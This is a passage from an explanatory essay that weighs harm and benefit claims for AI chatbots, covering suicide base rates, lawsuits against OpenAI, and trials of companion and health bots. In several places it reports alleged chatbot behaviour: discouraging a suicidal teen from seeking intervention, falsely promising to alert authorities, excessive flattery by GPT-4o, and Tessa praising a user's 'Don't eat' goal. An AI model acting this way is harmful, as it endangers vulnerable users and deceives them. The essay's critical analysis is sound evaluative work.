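The number could also be lower than eleven. Blaming a chatbot for a death may be right, but it doesn't establish that the person would otherwise have lived. About 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or some 14,000 a week. ChatGPT's 800 million users were about a tenth of humanity. If their risk was average, around 1,400 of them would have died by suicide every week even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some would have talked to it in their last days, and their families would have found those conversations.

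(Public Citizen reports that Sam Altman put the number of suicidal people who may be using ChatGPT each week at about 1,500, which looks absurd beside OpenAI's 1.2 million. He had probably done much the same sum and was counting deaths.)

The harm to look for is therefore any excess over the expected 1,400 deaths a week, which a list of cases can't reveal. This should not reassure the company, because if ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1%, the 14 extra deaths a week, or more than 700 a year, would be too few to distinguish from the ordinary variation in the total. ChatGPT could equally be preventing that many deaths without anyone noticing.

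In an individual case, the content of the conversation can make causation more or less plausible. Heavy use alone is weak evidence, since despair might explain both the use and the death. The evidence is stronger if the bot supplied a method, or steered the person away from help shortly before the death. The Raine family alleges in its lawsuit that Adam wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and try to stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him not to. OpenAI denies causing his death, but if the exchange happened as described, it came when another person might have stepped in.

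### Why rare harms need surveillance

A randomised trial would deal with the problem of causation, but it has to be enormous for any rare harm, not only for suicide. Suppose a harm strikes one user in 10,000 over the period of a trial, and researchers want to know whether a safer version halves it. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

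Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real halving. The formula gives about 470,000 people in each group, or nearly a million in all. Even then, the researchers would expect only about 47 cases in one group and 24 in the other.

A trial with 500 people in each group would most likely include no cases of a very rare harm, even if the product made that harm more likely. When a company says that nobody came to serious harm in its trial, anyone assessing the claim should apply the rule of three: if none of n users were harmed, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. With 500 users, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 167.

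Medicine deals with this by monitoring products after they go on sale. In 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The trials before approval were too small to settle whether it caused a rare bowel obstruction. Within a year, doctors' reports to a national monitoring system exposed the problem, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999. Later studies put the risk at around one infant in 10,000.

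Doing the same for chatbots would be harder. Vaccinations are recorded, and so are obstructions, because the child goes to hospital. A chatbot company has the conversations but usually doesn't learn what happened to the user afterwards, and health authorities record deaths but don't have the conversations. Somebody would have to link the two sets of records, with strong privacy protection, and compare the deaths among users with the number expected among similar people. Until that happens, a company can't credibly claim that its product has no effect on suicide, and its critics can't give a reliable death toll.

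### What counts as knowing

How large a harm is and what the company knew about it are separate questions. A company's claim that the benefits outweigh the harm is a judgement others can check if the company measured the harm first. Otherwise the claim is a guess, even if the product turns out to be good.

A timeline is the most useful tool here. It should show when the company received the first warning, when it first measured the problem, when it chose to release the product or keep it running, and when it made a repair. A failed test of the flaw, sent to the person who approved the release, is much stronger evidence that the company knew about it than a general remark that AI may be dangerous.

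Replika falls somewhere between these. According to a Harvard case study cited by Public Citizen, the company's own research found that its heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, trauma or terminal illness. Its executives considered turning Replika into a mental-health app but decided against it. Kuyda said: "What if they come to our app and something bad happens". That was a sensible reason not to sell Replika as therapy. But vulnerable people were already using it, so the company could foresee the danger whether or not it had evidence that anyone had been harmed.

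A company can also hold information that none of its staff has read. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team assigned to review millions of ChatGPT messages that cannot keep up with the disturbing material. This is believable, because if a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning in a week, OpenAI would need 2,500 full-time reviewers for that category alone.

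This matters most if the product leads users to expect that someone is monitoring their conversations. The Florida Attorney General's Office repeats a family's allegation that ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide in 2025, that it would alert the authorities if he gave specific plans for an imminent suicide, and then did not. To judge a deployer's review system, we need to know how many conversations the software flags, how many a person reads, how long that takes, and what that person can do next.

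### What the states say OpenAI knew

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Altman as a defendant. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of knowingly releasing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and "suppressing internal safety warnings". The evidence in the complaint varies greatly in strength.

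The complaint quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company wrote that the model might respond to unsafe requests with "advice on committing crimes". This shows that OpenAI knew of a general weakness and disclosed it. The complaint also quotes Altman's remarks in 2015 about AI ending the world, but these are almost no evidence that he knew a chatbot released nine years later might encourage a teenager's suicide.

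The most serious allegations concern the launch of GPT-4o in 2024. Florida says OpenAI brought the launch forward to beat Google by a day, cut safety testing from months to one week, and went ahead after Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. According to the complaint, OpenAI's preparedness team later conceded that the testing had been "squeezed". Raine and Enneking both used GPT-4o, which OpenAI later admitted had become too flattering.

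If these allegations are true, they show that OpenAI chose not to look very hard for problems, but not quite that it knew what it would have found. The preparedness team assesses catastrophic risks, which is different from testing how a chatbot talks to a suicidal boy over several months. But OpenAI told the court in the Raine case that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental-health testing. Dated test records could largely settle this factual disagreement.

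Florida also relies heavily on newspaper articles and private lawsuits. It makes every allegation except those about the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes them but doesn't claim direct knowledge. It also repeatedly asserts in its complaint that ChatGPT's harms outweigh any benefits, without measuring either. A judge should not accept that claim without evidence, just as a judge should not accept a company's unsupported claim that the benefits outweigh the harms.

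Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite whistleblowers and internal watchdogs as signs that OpenAI should have known of the dangers, and accuse it of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing. But the states have the same lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, so as evidence of the facts the eight lawsuits are closer to one source than to eight.

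The attorneys general emphasise what OpenAI told the public. The Arizona Attorney General's Office accuses the company of deception in the headline of its announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. According to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026), Nebraska's attorney general also says the company misled people into believing that ChatGPT was safe, and is suing under two consumer-protection laws and a law on designing online services for children. Under many consumer-protection laws, a state can win by showing that a company's statements were misleading, without proving exactly what its executives knew. A victory for the states would not necessarily establish what OpenAI knew.

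OpenAI has mostly answered in public by describing its protections. Responding to the eight states, it said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. In its reply to the Florida suit, it mentioned a tool that estimates users' ages, a more protective version for minors, and parental controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. The company added, "We know pointing to this work will not bring a child back."

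These measures may be good, but they don't rebut an allegation about what OpenAI knew in 2024. They also aren't an admission of fault. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier fault, partly because doing so would discourage companies from making repairs. Anyone judging a benefit claim would be wise to do the same.

Texas has since sued OpenAI too, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California followed on 16 November 2026 with a suit over a hacking attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices.

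Better evidence about what OpenAI knew may come from a separate investigation. Miller (2026) reported in *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* that in June 2026 state attorneys general were demanding internal documents from the company, including some on the safety of minors. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" and that it works every day "to safely bring its benefits to people". Test results and emails from before the launch of GPT-4o would show whether anyone at the company weighed those benefits against this particular harm.

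## Testing the claimed benefit: the evidence on companion bots

A company that can't say how often its bot harms people may still have good evidence that the bot helps them. The best-known evidence for a companion bot is the finding Kuyda cited in defence of Replika, that the app stops some users from killing themselves. If that were established, it would outweigh many flaws. But the finding comes from a survey, and most of the stricter tests researchers have since run found a much smaller benefit from companion bots.

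### The survey behind the suicide claim

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. The researchers recruited them in late 2021 by emailing randomly chosen people from a list of the app's users, and gave each student a $20 gift card for a survey that took 40 to 60 minutes. Nine in ten counted as lonely on a standard questionnaire. In their written answers, 30 students (3%) volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One called it "solely responsible for me not taking my own life" on at least one occasion.

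These answers deserve some weight because the 30 students brought up suicide themselves, so they weren't agreeing with a leading question. Others with the same experience may not have mentioned it. But 36.7% of the participants reported no positive outcome, and the survey had no comparison group.

Requiring a month's use also creates survivorship bias, because the survey leaves out anyone who has stopped using the bot or died. Suppose a bot makes 100 people with suicidal thoughts feel better and another 100 feel worse. If 80 of the first group but only 10 of the second are still using it a month later, a survey of current users will include eight people it helped for every one it harmed.

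People who liked Replika were probably more willing to spend an hour answering questions about it. According to 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?*, one user posted an invitation from Replika to join "an amazing study about humans and artificial intelligence".

There is also no way to check what the students who credited Replika with saving them would have done without it. Most people who seriously consider suicide don't go on to attempt it, so some of the 30 might have avoided an attempt with help from a friend or a different app, or with no help at all. Others may be right that Replika saved them. The paper is also inconsistent about what Replika prevented. Its abstract refers to suicidal thoughts, but its results section refers to suicide attempts, which are much rarer.

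Even if Replika did help, we don't know which part of it did. In 2021 the app combined text from a language model with scripts written by clinical psychologists, and it immediately referred users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. If the scripts or the crisis referrals were what helped, the survey is poor evidence that users benefit from the free-flowing conversation that makes companion bots both attractive and risky.

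The app has also changed a lot since then. 404 Media reports that in 2023 users complained of sexually aggressive messages from their Replikas. The company then cut off erotic role-play, which distressed some users so much that moderators of a Replika forum posted crisis hotlines. We can't tell from a 2021 survey whether the later versions prevented more suicides than they contributed to.

Maples and colleagues were aware of some of these problems. Citing selection bias and possible contrary evidence, they wrote that their positive findings "must be further studied before drawing conclusions". (They also suggested, less cautiously, that a bot's lack of judgement "may be lifesaving".)

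### How the company used the result

The finding was publicized without the caveat. 404 Media describes a post on Replika's Reddit forum, apparently from the company, saying the study showed how Replika "can help people feel better and live happier lives". Kuyda promoted the suicide result on podcasts, and in January 2024 she announced a new mental-health coach called Tomo. The survey's participants had never used Tomo, so the results were not evidence about it.

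When Kuyda later cited the finding to Rödder, she attributed it to "a study we did with Harvard that was published in Nature". If she meant this survey, both details are wrong. Researchers at Stanford ran it, and it appeared in *npj Mental Health Research*, a specialist journal from the same publisher as *Nature*. She may have been confusing it with work on loneliness by researchers at Harvard Business School, but they tested their own bot. The second mistake is common. *AI chatbot Replika helped students avoid suicide* (Carbonaro, 2024) and the podcast page *AI Friends, Real Relationships with Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's Founder & CEO* (The Cognitive Revolution) also placed the study in *Nature*. This mistake matters because *Nature* is one of the most selective scientific journals, and readers will assume that a claim published there has survived unusually tough scrutiny.

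The 3% figure has also been attributed to Replika users in general, although the survey covered only students who had used the app for over a month. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), an academic review, says that 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped prevent their suicide. Applying that figure to Replika's 30 million users would imply that the app had saved 900,000 people from a suicide attempt, which the survey does not support.

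In January 2025, three advocacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, to investigate Replika's maker, Luka. One of them, the Tech Justice Law Project, says the company promised vulnerable people therapeutic benefits without clinical validation (TJLP, 2025). This is an accusation by campaigners, but a survey with no comparison group would not count as clinical validation in medicine.

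### Relief that lasts for a conversation

The evidence is better for short-term relief from loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) ran several randomised experiments with a bot they had built, called Jessie. In one, paid online participants spent 15 minutes chatting with Jessie, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube, or sitting alone without a device. On a scale of 0 to 100, loneliness fell by about 7 points in both the Jessie and stranger groups. It fell by 3 points among the YouTube viewers, which could have been chance, and rose by 5 among those who sat alone.

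The researchers concluded that the bot relieved loneliness about as well as a person did. But only 54 people in the analysis had talked to Jessie and 46 to a stranger, too few to detect a modest difference between the bot and a person. The comparison with doing nothing also makes the bot look more helpful than it was. Jessie's users ended up about 12 points better off than the people who sat alone, but 5 of those points came from the people who sat alone feeling worse.

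A longer experiment tested whether the relief lasted. For a week, 314 people chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes a day while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. On average, the first group was about 6 points less lonely after a chat than before it, and their loneliness clearly dropped after chatting every day. But loneliness also fell over the week among the people with no bot, by about 1.4 points a day. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily questions may have made these people feel that somebody cared.

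The relief doesn't seem to have lasted overnight. If it had, Jessie's users should have been less lonely before their next chat than the people with no bot. Their loneliness averaged 36.6 before chats, while the people with no bot scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. De Freitas writes in his later review that the benefits "do not accumulate across sessions".

The companion design does seem to matter for this short-term relief. In another experiment, with 1,381 people, loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with Jessie but only 2.1 after one with a formal, businesslike assistant running on the same language model. People said Jessie made them feel heard. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the research, the loneliest people benefited most. That would be an important point in the bots' favour, but unusually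 high scores on any such scale tend to fall the next time people are measured, whatever they do in between.

### Trials lasting several weeks

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (roughly, how satisfied people are with their relationships and social life), or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

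This trial could easily have missed a small effect. With about 78 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, which is enough to move someone with an average score above about 67% of the group. The result is evidence against a large benefit from three weeks of Replika, but it's compatible with a small benefit or a small harm.

After one week and again after two, the Replika group scored higher on what Guingrich and Graziano call the desire to socially connect. They measured this by asking participants whether they wanted or needed someone to talk to, support, or company "right now". They interpret the higher scores as a greater wish to connect with other people, which would be encouraging, but someone the bot had left feeling lonely might well say yes to all three questions. The difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

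They also found that participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but scores on the separate social-health questionnaire showed no matching pattern. This bears on the suicide survey because it suggests that users can sincerely report that a bot has improved their lives when a broader measure doesn't pick up any improvement.

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study that used a tougher comparison than word games. Researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group chatted with Sam, a bot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, another texted with a randomly chosen fellow student, and the third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less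 lonely. Sam was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, although students who talked to it were in a less negative mood afterward than those who wrote in the journal.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, thinks people may need to give support as well as receive it. De Freitas objects that the students had briefly met their partners in person before the trial, and that it's unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. The first objection is a good one, since even a short meeting might turn a stranger into a possible friend. But a company that aimed to make people less lonely could arrange such meetings too.

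Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, points out that university students have plenty of people around them, and that bots might do more for isolated groups such as the elderly. The evidence on that is limited. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) combined eight randomised trials with 611 participants and found a small reduction in symptoms of depression. Only three of the trials measured loneliness, and their combined result was consistent with anything from an enormous benefit to a large harm. Most of the eight trials tested physical robots, so they may not tell us much about phone apps.

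A six-week trial also found benefits. De Freitas, one of its authors, reports that college students given a wellness-oriented companion ended up less lonely, with better well-being and a stronger sense of connection to their university, than students who weren't given one. This is the best evidence so far that a companion bot can do good for longer than an evening. But the comparison group received nothing, so some of the improvement may have come from having a daily routine or expecting to feel better. The trial also tested an app designed to support well-being, so a company selling a romantic partner or a fictional character can't use the result as evidence for its own product.

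### What a warmer bot adds

The largest of these trials, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied how hard a bot tried to befriend people. It recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to resemble the national population, to talk to a bot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

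The researchers made five versions of the bot by adjusting the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-70B, a freely available language model from Meta. The warmest versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in the user's life, while the coldest were formal and avoided any hint of a relationship. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics, with a bot that either did or didn't remember earlier chats.

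The results are easy to misread without knowing who was compared with whom. In the table, points are percentage points of the scale used, and SD means standard deviation.

| Groups compared | Assigned by chance? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warm bots and cold bots | Yes | With warm bots, mood after a chat was 2.5 points better, sadness when conversations ended 6.0 points higher, and the feeling of being understood 10.3 points higher |
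| Warm bots and cold bots | Yes | After a month, no detectable difference in emotional health (0.00 SD) or social health (0.04 SD) |
| Emotional topics and politics | Yes | With emotional topics, reliance on the bot was 8.6 points higher and emotional health 0.06 SD worse |
| Bots with and without memory | Yes | No detectable difference in emotional or social health |
| A month of emotional chats and a single chat | No | No detectable difference in emotional health |
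| A month of political chats and a single chat | No | Slightly better emotional health after the month |

Kirk and colleagues say in their summary that four weeks of AI use brought "no discernible benefit to psychosocial health". Everyone in the trial talked to a bot, so this doesn't show that people with a bot did no better than people without one. In the randomised comparison, a warm bot did no more for people's health than a cold one, but both might have helped equally. The single-chat group is the closest to a comparison group without a bot. However, the researchers didn't assign people to it at random, and the people who discussed politics for a month did slightly better than that group.

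The evidence on the narrower question of warmth is strong. The 95% confidence interval for warmth's effect on emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. Even at the top of that range, a warm bot would lift an average person only from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The study had enough participants that it would probably have detected a worthwhile benefit from warmth over those four weeks. The memory result also weakens De Freitas's complaint that Sam may have been forgetful.

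The appeal of the warm bots faded too. In the first session people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile people grew sadder about the conversations ending, especially with the warm bots. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning they came to want the bot more over the month but like it less. They estimate that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm bot instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the warm bot also discussed emotional topics.

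Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the bot. Being sad to lose something is normal, so it would be wrong to call these people addicted. But they also felt less understood over the same month, which is worrying because people in a healthy friendship usually get more from each other as they grow closer.

The participants were also members of the general public in a carefully supervised study. Very lonely people who seek out a commercial companion and talk to it for hours might benefit more or suffer more.

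### Following users for a year

No randomised trial has followed companion-bot users for nearly as long as some people use the bots. For longer periods, we have to rely on surveys of people who chose to use the bots themselves. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later.

People who used the bots heavily at the start tended to still do so a year later, and heavy use at that point went with lower well-being. This indirect effect was tiny. Someone whose initial use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. The figure was about 0.02 for people who used the bots more for companionship or told them more about themselves. Use at the start had no significant direct link to well-being a year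 later.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that time with bots replaces time with people, since heavier users reported spending less time with others in person. But they measured in-person time only in the second survey, when they also measured bot use and well-being again, so they can't establish which came first. An illness or a divorce may lead someone to see fewer friends, feel worse and talk to a bot more.

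The loss of 63% of the participants adds to the uncertainty. Most had left the recruitment platform, but heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for these differences as far as they could. They also couldn't tell how Character.AI had changed its bots during the study.

A separate survey points in a similar direction. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. Folk told 404 Media that chatbot use and loneliness had "a reciprocal relationship", each seeming to increase the other, and compared chatbots to "social junk food". But he warned against calling it a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could be causing both.

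### Which claims the evidence supports

A company can fairly say that many adults feel less lonely right after talking to a companion bot, provided it has tested its own product. Like a painkiller's, this relief is a real benefit even if it doesn't last, and someone who feels wretched at 3 a.m. may have nobody else to talk to. But the company shouldn't claim that its product "reduces loneliness" on the basis of an hour's relief, just as a painkiller's maker can't advertise it as a cure.

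To make that larger claim, a company needs a randomised trial of its own app that measures loneliness well after the last conversation. The six-week trial provides some of this evidence for the wellness app it tested. The only trial described here that used Replika found no effect on loneliness, so it does not support the claim for that app.

Of 1,006 long-term student users of Replika, 30 credited a 2021 version with stopping a suicide attempt. The company can cite that result, but it doesn't show that the app prevents suicide, and none of the trials above was designed to test that. A useful trial would randomly assign people with suicidal thoughts to the current app or to good existing support, have clinicians monitor both groups, and measure how those thoughts changed over several months.

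The same limits apply to critics. These studies don't show that companion bots make most people lonelier, and UBC's researchers warn against reading their trial that way. A small average effect can also hide large benefits for some users and serious harm to others.

The biggest gap in this research concerns teenagers, who are at the centre of many of the lawsuits. The youngest participants were university students, so none of these studies support a company that defends a known flaw by saying its bot comforts lonely 14-year-olds.

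## Choosing the right comparison: health, education and public-service apps

The companion-bot trials reached different answers partly because they compared the bots with different things, from sitting alone to texting a fellow student. The choice of comparison matters even more for mission-driven apps. Their makers can often argue that users have no doctor, teacher or official to turn to, so an app that makes mistakes is better than nothing. This argument is strong if users would otherwise have nothing, but deployers seldom check whether that is true.

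### Four things to compare an app with

A deployer can compare its app with no help, a waiting list, the service the app replaces, or the best alternative the same money could buy. An invented example shows how much the choice matters. In a district where 1,000 people have a treatable illness, a health app gets 600 of them the right treatment within a month. That figure accounts for the app's mistakes.

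| What people would have without the app | Correctly treated, out of 1,000 | Difference the app makes |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 400 | +200 |
| A waiting list for a clinic | 450 | +150 |
| A nurse phone line, which the app would replace | 650 | −50 |
| The same phone line, improved with the money for the app | 700 | −100 |

The company could truthfully advertise that 50% more people get the right treatment with its app than with no help. A health service that closed the phone line to pay for the app would still make its patients worse off.

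The table assumes that the nurses can answer every call. If they can take only 300 of the 1,000 calls, they get 195 people the right treatment, and 280 of the other 700 manage by themselves, for a total of 475. Giving everyone the app is then much better, at 600, even though a nurse is better than the app for any one patient. Keeping the nurses for 300 people and giving the app to the other 700 is better still, at 615.

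The right comparison depends on the decision someone is making. A charity working where there is no service can fairly compare its app with no help. A health service that is about to close a phone line has to compare the app with the phone line, counting the calls that go unanswered. Anyone deciding how to spend money should also compare the app with what else the money could buy.

### An AI tool that checks clinicians' work

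Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has produced some of the best evidence on any AI health tool. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. AI Consult, which Penda built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks the officers' notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Since the patients would see a clinical officer anyway, care with the tool should be compared with care at the same clinics without it.

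For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when an early version of the system was in use. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes. In 118 visits, though, a risk in the clinician's first notes was gone from the final notes. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that follow-up found no patient was harmed by the bad advice.

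Penda's own quality team had checked 100 randomly chosen cases soon after launch and found no harmful advice. If the true rate of harmful advice was 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be less than 1 in 1,000. The two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards or seen rather different cases, which is a good reason not to rely on a deployer's own audit.

Penda then redesigned the tool and randomly gave half its clinicians access to it. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These percentages come from physicians' ratings of a random sample of 5,666 visits, though OpenAI announced them as coming from 39,849 visits. (The study's two groups add up to 39,579.) OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians and took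 part in the analysis, but the physicians didn't know which visits had involved AI.

The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 50%. These rates are surprisingly high, and *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that they may have inflated the improvement. The physicians also agreed only modestly about what counted as an error.

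The comparison also didn't isolate the effect of the software, because Penda coached the clinicians in the AI group, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to encourage them, and told each one how they ranked at acting on red alerts. In the first month, before most of this began, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could have been due to chance. A clinic that buys the software without the coaching shouldn't expect the 13% reduction.

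Patients' health needs to be measured separately, even though fewer errors on paper should improve it. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said a week later that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily have been due to chance, and over 60% of patients hadn't answered the follow-up call.

Independent researchers and Penda staff then ran a stricter trial. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes the trial, which followed 9,691 patients from April to July 2025 and counted treatment failures, such as death or unresolved symptoms, within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The two groups had different mixes of patients from each clinic, and after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers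 estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. But the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't establish that patients benefited.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the result as a 23% decrease in failures, which readers could easily mistake for a fall in the raw numbers. In the same article, Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Treatment rarely fails in primary care, so the problem of measuring rare outcomes applies to this benefit too.

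Penda can still say that AI Consult improves recorded care at very little cost, but not yet that it makes patients healthier. Clinicians who used it in the trial wrote better notes and treatment plans. Independent reviewers attributed no serious harm to it, although the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Model fees were about four cents a patient, or about $8 for each failure prevented if the researchers' central estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right.

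It also can't cite either study as evidence that AI gives more people access to care, because every patient in both studies saw a clinician. Clinics can also improve without the tool. Penda had earlier raised its clinicians' adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% with a simple rule-based system and other quality work. That system covered only some common conditions, but a clinic network starting from scratch should compare AI Consult with a similar system as well as with doing nothing.

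### What a waiting list can and can't show

Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College in the United States, did well in a trial that compared it with a waiting list. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues, describes how 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder were recruited, and 106 of them were randomly assigned to use Therabot while the rest waited for it. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by 51% on average among Therabot's users, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%.

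In the Therabot trial's published results, depression scores fell over eight weeks by 7.9 points among people using Therabot and by 4.2 points among those on the waiting list, on a scale that goes up to 27. So more than half of the improvement would probably have happened without Therabot. The other 3.7 points are still a worthwhile gain.

Even that gain may be overstated, because people who know help is coming may put off looking for it elsewhere. The trial also can't support senior author Nicholas Jacobson's claim that the results were comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy", because none of the participants were assigned to see a therapist. Heinz and colleagues call for a study that makes that comparison.

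Staff also monitored the users, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and correcting 13 inappropriate replies from Therabot. Michael Heinz, the first author, says that no generative AI system is ready to work fully on its own in mental health. A similar bot without such staff is a different and riskier product, so a company can't use Therabot's results to justify it.

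*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller trial, in which 147 adults were randomly assigned to a therapy app called ChatMind, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to nothing for three weeks. On one of two depression scales, ChatMind's users improved by 0.47 standard deviations more than people who got nothing, and ChatGPT's users by 0.44 more. The researchers found no significant difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT on any measure. With so few participants, they could have missed a modest difference, but ChatMind's maker couldn't use this trial to argue that the app's special design helps.

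*AI Mental Health Apps*, a 2026 assessment by the American children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, describes a study that compared a purpose-built AI chatbot with ELIZA, a conversation program from the 1960s with no modern AI. People who used ELIZA improved more than people who used the AI chatbot.

Most of the evidence comes from easier comparisons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, combined 14 randomised trials and found a small average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations. They left out trials in which the comparison group also had a chatbot, so their result doesn't show whether one bot is better than a simpler one. The average is also a poor guide to any particular product, because they calculated that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly be anything from a large harm (−0.85) to a very large benefit (1.67).

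A waiting list is still the right comparison for someone who really is waiting months for treatment. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* describes a trial that tested a chatbot on people already waiting for eating-disorder treatment. But it is a mistake to take a result from people who had to wait and apply it to people who could have seen someone that week.

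### When the deployer closes the alternative

In March 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, told its staff it would close a helpline it had run for more than 20 years. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, the chair of its board described "a transition to Tessa", a chatbot the charity had paid researchers to develop.

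Tessa had some good evidence behind it. In a trial with college students, worries about weight and shape fell more among those who used it than in a comparison group, and the difference was still there six months later. But its developers had also published examples of it failing. In one, Tessa asked a user to set a small healthy-eating goal, the user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated them on their hard work.

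The helpline had problems too. Nearly 70,000 people had used it the year before. It couldn't respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for an answer. Many callers were suicidal or in medical danger, and the volunteers had no crisis training. A fair comparison would have used this overloaded helpline rather than an ideal one.

Even so, Tessa was no substitute for the helpline. It offered a course on body image, and Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who led its development, said it wasn't a "listening ear" like the helpline. The trial had compared the course with no course, so it didn't test whether a bot could do the work of trained volunteers.

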